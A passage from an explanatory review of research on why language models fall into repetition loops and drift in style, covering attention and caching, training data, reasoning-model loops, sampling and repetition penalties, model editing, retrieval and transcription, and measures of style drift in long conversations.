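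A continuing loop also crowds out the rest of the context. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that a 14-billion-weight model attended mostly to the first few tokens of its context and the most recent 128. Once a loop fills those 128 tokens, the model has little other recent text to continue from.

Software that saves memory can make this worse. To avoid repeating work, a system stores the attention calculations for earlier tokens in a cache. When the cache fills up, some systems discard the tokens that have received the least attention, and during a loop those are nearly all the tokens outside the loop. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that detects a loop and removes the repeated tokens from the cache instead. On prompts designed to provoke loops, the tool lowered the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. This is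 good causal evidence that the recent copies sustain a loop, but it doesn't isolate the role of induction heads, because the tool removes the copies for every head.

### Training text or the trained network

Li and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves mainly because their training text is repetitive. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its passages were, split it into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

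Repetitive passages may differ from others in ways besides repetition, so Li and colleagues also ran an experiment. During training they hid a random 60% of the repeated phrases from the model's attention, so that it couldn't rely on earlier copies to predict later ones. With greedy decoding, rep-2 fell from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.3%. But hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 22.0 to 28.3. Some repetition in real text is worth learning, especially of words tied to the topic.

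The pattern also held for a larger model, Llama 2 7B. Its rep-2 was 47.8% without further training, 15.1% after training on instructions and answers that contained little repetition, and 54.1% after training on a more repetitive set.

The rival view is that the trained network, including its copying heads, causes the repetition. This is plausible partly because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues, who measured the self-reinforcement effect, put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia text. A model that only reproduced its training data would rarely loop, so something in the network must turn ordinary reuse of words into endless copying. Model size also matters. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion weights, but fell little beyond that.

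Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026). The test starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token, giving the model only the last two tokens each time. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts ended at a token that kept producing itself.

Among small models of similar size trained on the same text, the share was 43% for Pythia, 5% for GPT-Neo and zero for RWKV and Mamba. Training text and model size therefore don't fully determine the share. Removing near-duplicate documents from the training text lowered a Pythia model's share only from 46% to 43%. This is weak evidence against the data account, because the model given the reduced collection was trained on much of it twice.

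Vera Zúñiga cautions that the test involves no generated text and that as few as nine tokens of preceding context can change a model's result completely. The models also differed in their training schedules and in how they split text into tokens. Because the test compares finished models, it can't refute an experiment that changed the training itself.

The two accounts may well describe different stages of the same process. Vera Zúñiga cites work in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. Repetition in the data could thus create the part of the network that later produces loops. Li and colleagues' experiment remains the strongest single piece of evidence that learning from repetition matters a great deal, but it does not rule out other causes.

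### Loops in reasoning models

By 2023 loops had become fairly rare in ordinary chatbots, but they returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

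Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

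Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, since a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly wouldn't loop more than the teacher. They describe two ways such errors could cause loops. In the first, the right step is hard to identify but going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones spreads the 70% evenly, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always chooses it.

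In the second case, the student is nearly right but has small, persistent biases. It reaches a contradiction, starts again, and makes the same mistake because the same option is still slightly more probable. One of the reasoning models did this on a problem about numbers divisible by 22.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced both patterns in small models trained to find paths through a simple network of points. Raising the temperature broke the loops but didn't correct what the models had learned. In the hard-step version, the model needed an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Endless loops in 1 of every 1,000 training examples were enough to make a loop grow steadily harder to leave. Rare faults in the training text might therefore have large effects, though these toy tasks are still only loosely linked to real reasoning.

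Duan and colleagues built a harder test in January 2026. Its 700 problems include long divisions to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The team distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
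| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before post-training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Duan and colleagues chose the problems to provoke loops. The same models looped in at most 7% of responses to AIME problems. Google and Anthropic have replaced the two commercial models in the table.

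Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size overall, but the trend depends on the type of loop. Statement loops became less common with size in both the distilled Qwen and the Qwen3 families, while numerical loops became more common in Qwen3. This difference makes their result easier to reconcile with that of Pipis and colleagues, who studied mathematical reasoning in words, where most loops were statement loops.

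Statement loops also had warning signs. Before a model began to repeat sentences exactly, it often restated the same ideas in different words, with many sentences opening with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise this stage from the model's internal activity. Depending on the model, the monitor detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, usually more than 1,300 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy responses, so stopping every flagged response would cut off many healthy ones.

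### Changing two tokens

In August 2026 Lee and colleagues showed that changing two tokens can prevent a loop. They had a Llama model continue 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found the point in each degenerate text where the dominant phrase began to recur. They replaced the first two tokens there with an alternative from the model's two most probable candidates, then let the model continue. The share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with nucleus sampling.

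The greedy result is clearer evidence because greedy decoding would otherwise have written the same loop again, whereas under sampling, a new random draw from the same point would have avoided the loop in some texts anyway. This is also not a ready-made fix, because a system can identify the start of a loop only after the loop has formed.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. Long loops depend mainly on the second, because it applies at every step. A model with a 0.99 probability of staying at each step is still in the loop after 50 steps 61% of the time, compared with 8% at a probability of 0.95. A slightly higher chance of leaving can therefore shorten loops a great deal, even if the model enters them just as often.

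Compressing a model seems to increase both risks. When Lee and colleagues removed parts of the Llama model and then briefly retrained it, the share of degenerate texts under nucleus sampling at least doubled, to between 12% and 15%.

### When a loop locks

Sampling is the oldest remedy for loops, since a randomly chosen token can break the repetition. But the usual sampling methods discard improbable tokens before choosing, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, October 2026) showed that this can remove the only tokens that would end the loop.

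Suppose a looping sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95. Sampling from the full distribution produces another complete copy 60% of the time, and ten more copies only 0.6% of the time. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the looping token reaches the threshold alone at every step. It is then the only candidate, so the loop continues for as long as the probabilities stay that high.

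Chen and Wang tested this rule on 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They repeated each of 150 short texts up to 200 times and calculated whether the model could leave the loop. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the model could not leave during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model. Without truncation, this happened for none of the texts. Because the researchers forced the repetition, these figures apply to loops that have already run for a long time and don't measure how often loops start.

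A loop can also run to the length limit without being locked. On prompts for structured output such as tables and lists, 53 of 360 answers from Qwen3-4B looped to the limit at a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation of the sampling distribution. Escape was possible with these settings but too unlikely to matter. With the developers' recommended settings, which do truncate the distribution, the number was 59.

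Raising the temperature to 1 cut the number to 24, and for Llama 3.1 8B it went from 40 to zero. However, only 23% of Llama's answers then contained at least 90% of the requested items, compared with 53% under the recommended settings. More randomness breaks loops, but it also makes the model more likely to pick a bad token when a better one is available.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. The common multiplicative penalty changes the logit z of a repeated token to

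$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\rho & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z\rho & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where the setting ρ is greater than 1. Suppose a camping list has already mentioned a torch, and the only two candidates for the next item are "torch", with a logit of 5, and "stove", with a logit of 4. Without a penalty, "torch" has a probability of 73%. With ρ = 1.15 its logit falls to 4.35 and its probability to 59%. With ρ = 1.30 the logit is 3.85 and the probability 46%, so greedy decoding now picks "stove".

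A repetition penalty makes a repeated token less probable even when that token is correct. In June 2026, Lazaridis and colleagues had Gemma 4 E4B write the same Rust program 30 times. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of the 30 attempts ran to the length limit as their syntax broke down. Rust's command for printing a line is `writeln!`, but once the penalty had lowered that token's probability, the model produced the nonexistent `writable!` instead. The penalty also corrupted refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not harm the code, and the larger 31B model showed no such damage in their Rust tests. These results come from one prompt on one small model, so they don't establish a safe setting for others.

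The multiplicative penalty also has a mathematical flaw, because its strength depends on the overall level of the model's logits, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit in the example would turn 5 and 4 into 15 and 14 without changing the probabilities. But a penalty of 1.15 would then lower the probability of "torch" to 28% instead of 59%.

Other penalties subtract from the logit instead:

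$$z' = z - \alpha c - \beta\,[c > 0]$$

Here c is the number of times the token has appeared. The frequency penalty α grows with each use, while the presence penalty β applies only once. Chen and Wang found that with a presence penalty of 1, most looping texts kept looping in ten of the 11 models, because the penalty stays fixed while the model's bias toward the loop keeps growing. A frequency penalty that counted the whole context eventually ended the loop in every text, but it also keeps growing for commas and the word "the".

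### Penalising only a continued phrase

A sampler called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", ignores single repeated tokens and looks for longer matches. If the last few tokens already appeared earlier in the same order, it penalises the token that came next on that occasion. The amount it subtracts from the logit is

$$\lambda\, b^{\,m-a} \quad \text{if } m \ge a$$

where m is the length of the match. With common default settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2), a match of two tokens costs 0.8, one of five costs 4.3 and one of eight costs 23. Matching stops at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so that the model can still reuse the layout of a table or a dialogue.

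*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY, which its first author created, with older methods in 16,566 outputs from three small models. It measured how often a chosen token extended a run of at least four tokens that had appeared before.

| Method | Steps that extended an earlier run |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
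| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 4.3% |

DRY cut the rate of repetition by 47%. A control that altered just as many tokens without looking for matches had almost no effect, so the reduction came from the matching. The outright ban reduced repetition further, but it lowered Llama 3 70B's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by more than ten percentage points. DRY caused no measurable loss on the same tests.

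Chen and Wang found larger losses in accuracy. DRY lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, apparently because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. Both studies used one of these sets, GSM8K, but they tested different models, and a 70-billion-weight model may favour the right token by a wider margin, which would make the penalty less likely to displace it. Developers who use DRY with a small model for reasoning should probably trust the less favourable result until they have run their own test.

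They also found that DRY can fail to break some loops. Because matching stops at colons and quotation marks, a looping record, such as a short line of data, never produces a long match. If the longest stretch without such a mark has six tokens, the match can't exceed five and the penalty can't exceed 4.3. In a controlled test, DRY failed to break 61% of loops with six-token stretches, but only 0.2% of those with eight-token stretches.

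The proposed remedy adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 answers from five models to structured prompts, DRY alone left 167 loops, 150 of which ran to the length limit. Adding the new penalty to DRY reduced this to 34 loops, none of which reached the limit. The new penalty alone left 92 loops, one of which reached the limit, and restored accuracy on mathematics. But when users explicitly asked for verbatim repetition, both DRY alone and the combination cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

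### Training and editing the model

Decoding remedies act each time a model writes, while training remedies try to change its preferences for good. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a term to the usual training objective for each earlier token c that isn't the correct next one:

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

If the model gives a wrong repeated token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1, so training pushes the probability of wrong repeats down. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the penalty lowered rep-2 from 47.1% to 36.8% with almost no change in perplexity. Hiding repeated phrases during training reduced repetition much more but clearly raised perplexity.

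After measuring self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues developed DITTO, a training method to counter it. DITTO trains the model on sentences repeated many times so that it gives each copy a lower probability than the one before. Xu and colleagues reported far fewer loops and no loss in perplexity. DITTO helped much less in Li and colleagues' comparison, where rep-2 fell only to 44.2%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

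Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by editing single neurons. They ranked neurons by how much each raised the probability of the looping token, then tested changes to the top candidates. In Gemma 4 E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output cut loops from 13 to 0 in 128 outputs. But they had chosen the neuron using those same prompts. On 96 new outputs, the edit lowered the count only from 6 to 4, preventing five loops and causing three new ones.

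Editing more components worked better. Across four Gemma models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 out of 384 new outputs, mostly in two of the models. All the loops occurred on reworded versions of the original prompts, so it is uncertain whether the edits would help with other tasks. The rankings also changed from one loop to the next, which suggests that no single neuron causes looping.

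Stopping the repetition doesn't always fix the output. Lazaridis and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens at the points where its loops began. On 400 prompts, the number of outputs with detected repetition fell from 181 to zero, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the length limit. In the larger Gemma models, the edits mostly replaced exact loops with endless self-correction. An edit that stops a model from repeating the wrong episode title doesn't help it recall the right one, though a retrieved episode list might supply it.

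## What retrieval does to repetition

Few studies directly test whether retrieval makes a model repeat itself less. The clearest ones appeared before 2025 and tested models that developers have since replaced. Retrieval might help a model that loops because it can't recall a fact, but it doesn't remove the recent copies of the repeated text that keep the loop going.

### RETRO against GPT

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT models with RETRO, a design that uses retrieval throughout pretraining. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar passages. A separate part of the network, the encoder, processes these passages, and the model uses the output to predict the next chunk.

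The comparison was unusually fair because both kinds of model trained on the same 330 billion tokens for the same number of steps, and RETRO's database contained only that training text. The main difference besides retrieval was that the RETRO models had about 15% more weights.

Each model continued 5,000 prompts by up to 200 tokens, using nucleus sampling at 0.9. Wang and colleagues counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

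| GPT weights | RETRO weights | GPT, repetitive | RETRO, repetitive | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 148 million | 2.86% | 2.26% | 21% |
| 357 million | 410 million | 1.70% | 1.50% | 12% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.44% | 0.96% | 33% |
| 8.3 billion | 9.5 billion | 1.40% | 1.12% | 20% |

On average, RETRO produced about 21% fewer repetitive continuations than GPT. The smallest gap at any one model size, 85 against 75, could easily be chance. But across all four sizes GPT produced 370 and RETRO 292, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. RETRO's extra weights probably explain little of the difference between the larger models, since GPT's rate barely changed between 1.3 and 8.3 billion weights.

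Wang and colleagues suggest that RETRO repeats itself less because it can refer to human-written text. Another possible explanation is that it predicts text better. The smallest RETRO model had slightly lower perplexity than the 357-million-parameter GPT model (12.99 against 13.18), yet it repeated itself more often (2.26% against 1.70%). So retrieval seems to have reduced repetition no more than enlarging the model to reach similar perplexity would have.

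Retrieval made fewer texts end in a repeated phrase, but it didn't make the texts less like one another. Self-BLEU, a measure of that similarity, stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 for every model.

### Why RETRO differs from ordinary RAG

An ordinary RAG system puts retrieved passages in the prompt, where they usually stay unchanged while the model generates text. RETRO processes its passages with a separate encoder, retrieves new ones every 64 tokens, and is trained to use them throughout pretraining.

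Wang and colleagues also put the best retrieved passage in front of GPT's usual input, with no extra training. Accuracy fell to around 24.5%. Without the passage, GPT averaged between 46.7% and 60.0% on nine tasks, depending on its size. They suspect that GPT gave too much weight to noisy passages.

That test measured accuracy, and current models are much better at using passages in a prompt. Still, it shows that the effect of retrieved text depends heavily on how the model receives it, so we have no good reason to expect the 21% reduction from an ordinary RAG system. An agent that searches repeatedly is somewhat closer to RETRO because it keeps receiving new text, but its searches are usually much further apart.

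### Retrieval at every token

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested a system that retrieves even more often. kNN-LM stores every position in a collection of text, along with the token that came next. At each step, it finds the stored positions most similar to the current one and mixes their next tokens into the model's own prediction:

$$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

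Here w is a possible next token, p_kNN is its probability according to the retrieved positions, p_LM is its probability according to the model, and λ is the weight given to retrieval, 0.25 in this test.

In one paper, a small GPT-2 model wrote 150-token continuations of 5,000 Wikipedia extracts. Retrieval lowered its score for repeated words from 0.57 to 0.53. With TRIME, a similar system that trains the model and retriever together, the score fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. The paper describes the improvement as marginal and probably insignificant. Three English teachers and editors compared continuations and preferred the ones without retrieval 51% of the time.

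The paper suggests that retrieval might even make it harder for a model to recover from bad text, because the system searches with that text and may find similar continuations. Under the formula, retrieval can make a loop either more or less likely to continue. Suppose a model in a loop gives each looping token a probability of 0.6, so it repeats a ten-token phrase in full 0.6% of the time. If the retrieved positions give those tokens a probability of 0.9, the mixture rises to 0.675 and the chance of a full repeat to 2%. If they give them 0.1, the mixture falls to 0.475 and the chance to 0.06%. The paper didn't measure which happens in real loops.

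### Variety in short answers

Lewis and colleagues compared the variety of text generated by the original RAG system and by BART, its counterpart without retrieval. The table shows the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

| Writer | *Jeopardy!* clues | Answers to search questions |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 32.4% | 70.7% |
| RAG-Token | 46.8% | 77.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 53.8% | 83.5% |
| People | 90.0% | 89.6% |

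The measure apparently pools all of a system's outputs. If so, most of BART's low score on clues probably comes from a lack of variety between clues, which reuse stock openings such as "This state has", rather than from loops within a clue.

In one published example, BART's clue for *The Divine Comedy* repeated a name, dividing the poem into "the Inferno, the Purgatorio & the Purgatorio". RAG-Sequence correctly named the third part "Paradiso". BART may have repeated a name because it couldn't recall the next one, much like the model that filled its list of constellations with "Volans". If so, retrieval prevented the repeat by supplying the missing name, though this is only one example.

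### Paragraphs written with and without search

In *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024) tested longer texts. Two Google models wrote paragraphs about researchers, other subjects with Wikipedia pages, past events and recent news. The models wrote from parametric knowledge, after a single search, or with a plan. To plan, the model outlined the text, wrote questions for each paragraph and searched again for the answers.

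The model wrote each paragraph's questions separately, so questions for different paragraphs could have covered the same facts. The team checked for repetition and found no noticeable problem. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the share of distinct three-word sequences with planning was within one percentage point of the share after a single search.

A single search raised the share of sequences that were not repeats in seven of the eight combinations, compared with no retrieval, but usually by less than one percentage point. The largest gain was for the bigger model's paragraphs on recent news, where the share rose from 94.6% to 98.3%. In a text of average length, that is a drop from about six repeated sequences to about two.

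Length may explain some of the gain, because longer texts tend to reuse more phrases and the texts without retrieval were longer in every combination. But it can't explain all of the gain. Without retrieval, the bigger model's paragraphs on subjects with Wikipedia pages were nearly as long as its news paragraphs, but 99.0% of their sequences were distinct. Perhaps the model padded its news paragraphs by restating the little information it had. These averages also don't show whether every text repeated a few phrases or a few texts had severe loops.

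### How retrieval could add repetition

Search results often contain duplicates, as when many sites carry the same news agency story. These duplicates probably encourage a model to copy, much as its own repeats do. If two copies are next to each other, the passage's first sentence comes right after its last, so a model that copies the passage to the end might start again from the beginning, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

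Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) ran the closest test in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked four open-weight models 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models had to rely on the supplied documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five different documents that all supported the answer, it answered 87.8% correctly.

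Ross and colleagues suggest that repeated evidence might inflate a model's confidence, but they report results only for the answers. They didn't count loops, and their setup would have hidden most of them. The models had to give the shortest possible answer, in at most 64 tokens, and the judge accepted any response that contained the right answer. A response that repeated the right name twenty times would probably have passed. The study is good evidence that duplicates add little useful information, but it doesn't show whether they make models repeat themselves.

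Retrieval increases copying. In tests by Godbole and colleagues, 74% to 86% of the two-word sequences in texts written after a single search also appeared in the retrieved material, compared with 16% to 33% without retrieval. Yet the texts written after a search were at least as varied internally as those written without retrieval. Copying from a source therefore needn't lead to loops, although it can make two answers from the same source sound alike.

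Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, found that standard RAG gave similar answers each time to open-ended questions, such as a request for school project ideas, and that retrieving more varied documents didn't necessarily make the answers more varied. They attribute this partly to systems that look for one reliable answer and keep no record of the ideas they have already given. Their system, which keeps such a record and searches for a new viewpoint each time, roughly doubled the variety of answers compared with direct prompting, with little loss of quality. The gain came from changing the whole procedure, so it isn't evidence that retrieval alone adds variety.

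### Loops in document transcription

Transcription is a useful test because the model has its whole source from the start. It only has to turn an image of a page into text, so it shouldn't need to recall or invent anything. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription on 496 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. It counted a response as degenerate if it contained repeated text and ran to the output limit, within a total of 8,192 tokens.

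Some models looped often, at rates of 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR, 11.7% for GLM-OCR and 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Cardoso and colleagues also trained five other models, first on correct transcriptions and then to prefer the better transcription in each pair. They deliberately kept looping outputs as examples of the worse transcription.

| Model | Before training | After training on transcriptions | After preference training |
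|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

Preference training lowered the degeneration rate for all five models, even though they transcribed the same pages. A rate of 0.20% is one page, so small differences mean little, but Gemma's drop from 80 looping pages to 20 is clearly real. The researchers work for Dharma-AI, which developed the method, and they report no degeneration rates for the commercial models in their comparison.

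A low looping rate didn't guarantee an accurate transcription. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only 0.60% of pages but scored 0.549 for accuracy, compared with 0.823 for olmOCR-2-7B.

Transcription may even cause some loops. Suppose a ledger has "paid in full" on a dozen lines. After writing those words, the model must continue from the right line. If it continues from an earlier one, it will soon reach the same words again and may repeat the mistake. This mechanism is a guess, but the results show that a model can loop even when given the complete source. They can't show whether the source makes loops rarer, because transcription is impossible without a source, which leaves nothing to compare against.

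### Whether a source can stop a loop

Retrieval might prevent some loops from starting. Lee and colleagues prevented many by changing two tokens where the repetition began, and a retrieved fact could do the same if it made a different token more probable there. Retrieval would probably help most with the doom looping that Lazaridis and colleagues describe, because that starts from an uncertain fact, but neither paper tested this.

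A retrieved passage would probably do much less to reduce repetition once a loop has started, since each new copy puts more text between it and the model's latest words. LoopGuard, the cache tool by Xu and colleagues, and the better repetition penalties act on the repetition directly.

Many loops also don't involve a missing fact. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are prone to loops partly because their training examples often include going back and rechecking. If a model keeps making the same algebra mistake, retrieving an encyclopedia article is unlikely to help. Decoding settings and training are therefore better first places to look for a fix than retrieval, which may be worth adding for other reasons.

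A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that counted loops in a current model with and without retrieval. Such a test would need many answers because loops are now rare in ordinary use. *LZ Penalty* (2025) calls them uncommon in leading services, though it documents one by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor. If 1% of answers looped and retrieval cut that by a fifth, researchers would need about 35,000 answers with retrieval and 35,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With prompts that caused loops 30% of the time, fewer than 1,000 of each would be enough to detect the same proportional cut. The test should also include irrelevant passages of the same length, since extra text alone might change how often a model loops.

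## Why style drifts over long texts and conversations

Style drift is harder to check for than repetition, which a program can find by comparing strings. There is also less research on it than on fabrication. Most of the experiments below test conversations, often with a model playing a character, so they are weaker evidence about a single long text like the badger story.

### Counting style

Style is how a text is written, as opposed to what it is about. A program can count many of its features, such as sentence length, lists, contractions, and how often the writer uses "I" or "you". Reading-level formulas combine sentence length with word length. Measuring formality or tone usually takes several counts, since a formal text tends to have long words, few contractions and no exclamation marks.

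Function words are especially useful. These are small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which depend less on the subject than nouns do. Suppose the badger story opens like this:

> The badger was cold. He ran to the old barn. It was dark, but he was not at all afraid.

Ten pages later, a similar moment reads:

> The badger, whose discomfort had become considerable, proceeded to the barn, the darkness of which he regarded without any apprehension.

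For comparison, here is a recipe written as plainly as the opening:

> Peel the onions. Cut them up. Put them in the pan with some oil. Stir them until they are soft.

Each passage has 20 words. The table uses only four function words, and the distance is the average difference between how often they occur in a passage and in the opening.

| Measure | Opening | Ten pages later | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
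| Words per sentence | 6.7 | 20 | 5 |
| "the" | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| "was" | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| "he" | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| "of" | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Distance from the opening, in points | 0 | 7.5 | 6.25 |

The later badger passage has clearly drifted, but the recipe scores almost as far from the opening, mainly because recipes have no hero and no past tense. A fair test must therefore keep the topic and the kind of text constant. It also needs far more than 20 words, since one extra "was" changes the rate here by five points.

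### Registers, fingerprints and judges

Multi-feature register analysis combines many counts into a few scales that a reader can interpret. The linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 version counts 67 features of English and groups those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved writing, which is chatty and personal, to informational writing.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček used this method on 16 models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the human one. They also compared the two parts of each human text and found that the second was on average 1.5 points more informational. Some change in style within a text is therefore normal, and a test shouldn't count every change as a failure.

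Other methods summarize the style of a whole text. To make a style embedding, for example, researchers train a neural network to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author. The network can pick up habits that nobody thought to count, but if each author in the training data writes about only one subject, it may learn to recognize the subjects instead.

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, used a simpler fingerprint that counts runs of two to four characters. They had models play eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. Every type faced the same scenarios, so a shared topic could not make two conversations by the same type look more alike. They measured how often two conversations by one type were more similar than two by different types. When they shuffled the customer labels, the score fell to about 0.5, the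 level expected by chance.

An LLM judge can assess tone directly, without a list of features. But Konnelly and colleagues cite a role-recognition test in which the best LLM judge was right about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. A judge also rarely shows which feature changed, so it works best alongside feature counts.

### Changes the user asked for

If a user asks for a more casual email, the style should change. Researchers can't determine from style measurements alone whether the user wanted a change, so when they study drift they also have to track what the user requested.

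In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to generate a dataset of 15,727 six-turn conversations, in which a user asks for an email, a tweet or another short text and then for revisions. They label a turn as drift only if the user requests a change of style or tone. By their counts, about 60% of the revisions meet this definition.

When the user asked for a new tone, consecutive versions shared 37% of their distinct words, compared with 55% for other revisions. The meaning changed much less, with an average embedding similarity of 0.90 between consecutive versions. ConvoDrift is therefore useful for testing whether a measure detects a change in tone when the content stays roughly the same, or whether a model follows a request to change tone.

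It can't show how often models drift without being asked to. Its conversations are also synthetic and short, and its labels mark only shifts between formal and casual language, so it wouldn't capture a model that slowly became pompous over 50 turns.

### Early and recent experiments

In the best-known early test, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other under different instructions. For example, one might have to reply in French while the other had to sound joyful. At each round the researchers swapped in a test question and scored the answer with a program, such as a language detector.

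Across 200 conversations, the model followed its instruction less and less over eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the instruction given to the other speaker. The instructions covered facts and answer formats as well as character and language, so the average doesn't measure style alone.

Newer models drift too, at least in very long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, play fictional characters such as the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. An LLM judge rated how well each reply matched the character's style, and the ratings fell as the conversations went on.

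The fall was steeper when the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed the character. Agreement between the judge and one researcher was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the trend is more reliable than any single rating. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats, so the later rounds represent extreme use.

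### The instruction's share of the context

The usual explanation for drift is that the style instruction gets less attention as the context grows, just as a useful passage can lose influence in a long prompt.

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in Llama 2 7B and found that the instruction's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the model had simply spread its attention evenly over more text, the decline would have been smooth. They suggest that the model's own text stays close to the instruction in its internal representation, while the other speaker's text introduces something new. Their mathematical argument for this uses a much simplified model.

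*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025), a study of models that produce speech, found a similar fall. When Step-Audio 2 mini was told to speak slowly, the share of its attention on that instruction dropped from 8.6% in the first turn to 0.6% in the fourth.

They tested five speech models on ten styles and 100 topics, for 1,000 four-turn conversations per model. The styles included sad, loud, fast and Indian-accented speech. They summarized drift as

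$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\max(IF_1 - IF_j,\, 0)$$

where IF_j is the percentage of replies in turn j that follow the instruction and K is the number of turns, here four. If a model followed the instruction in 90% of first replies and then in 60%, 40% and 20%, the drops would be 30, 50 and 70 points, and D would be 50.

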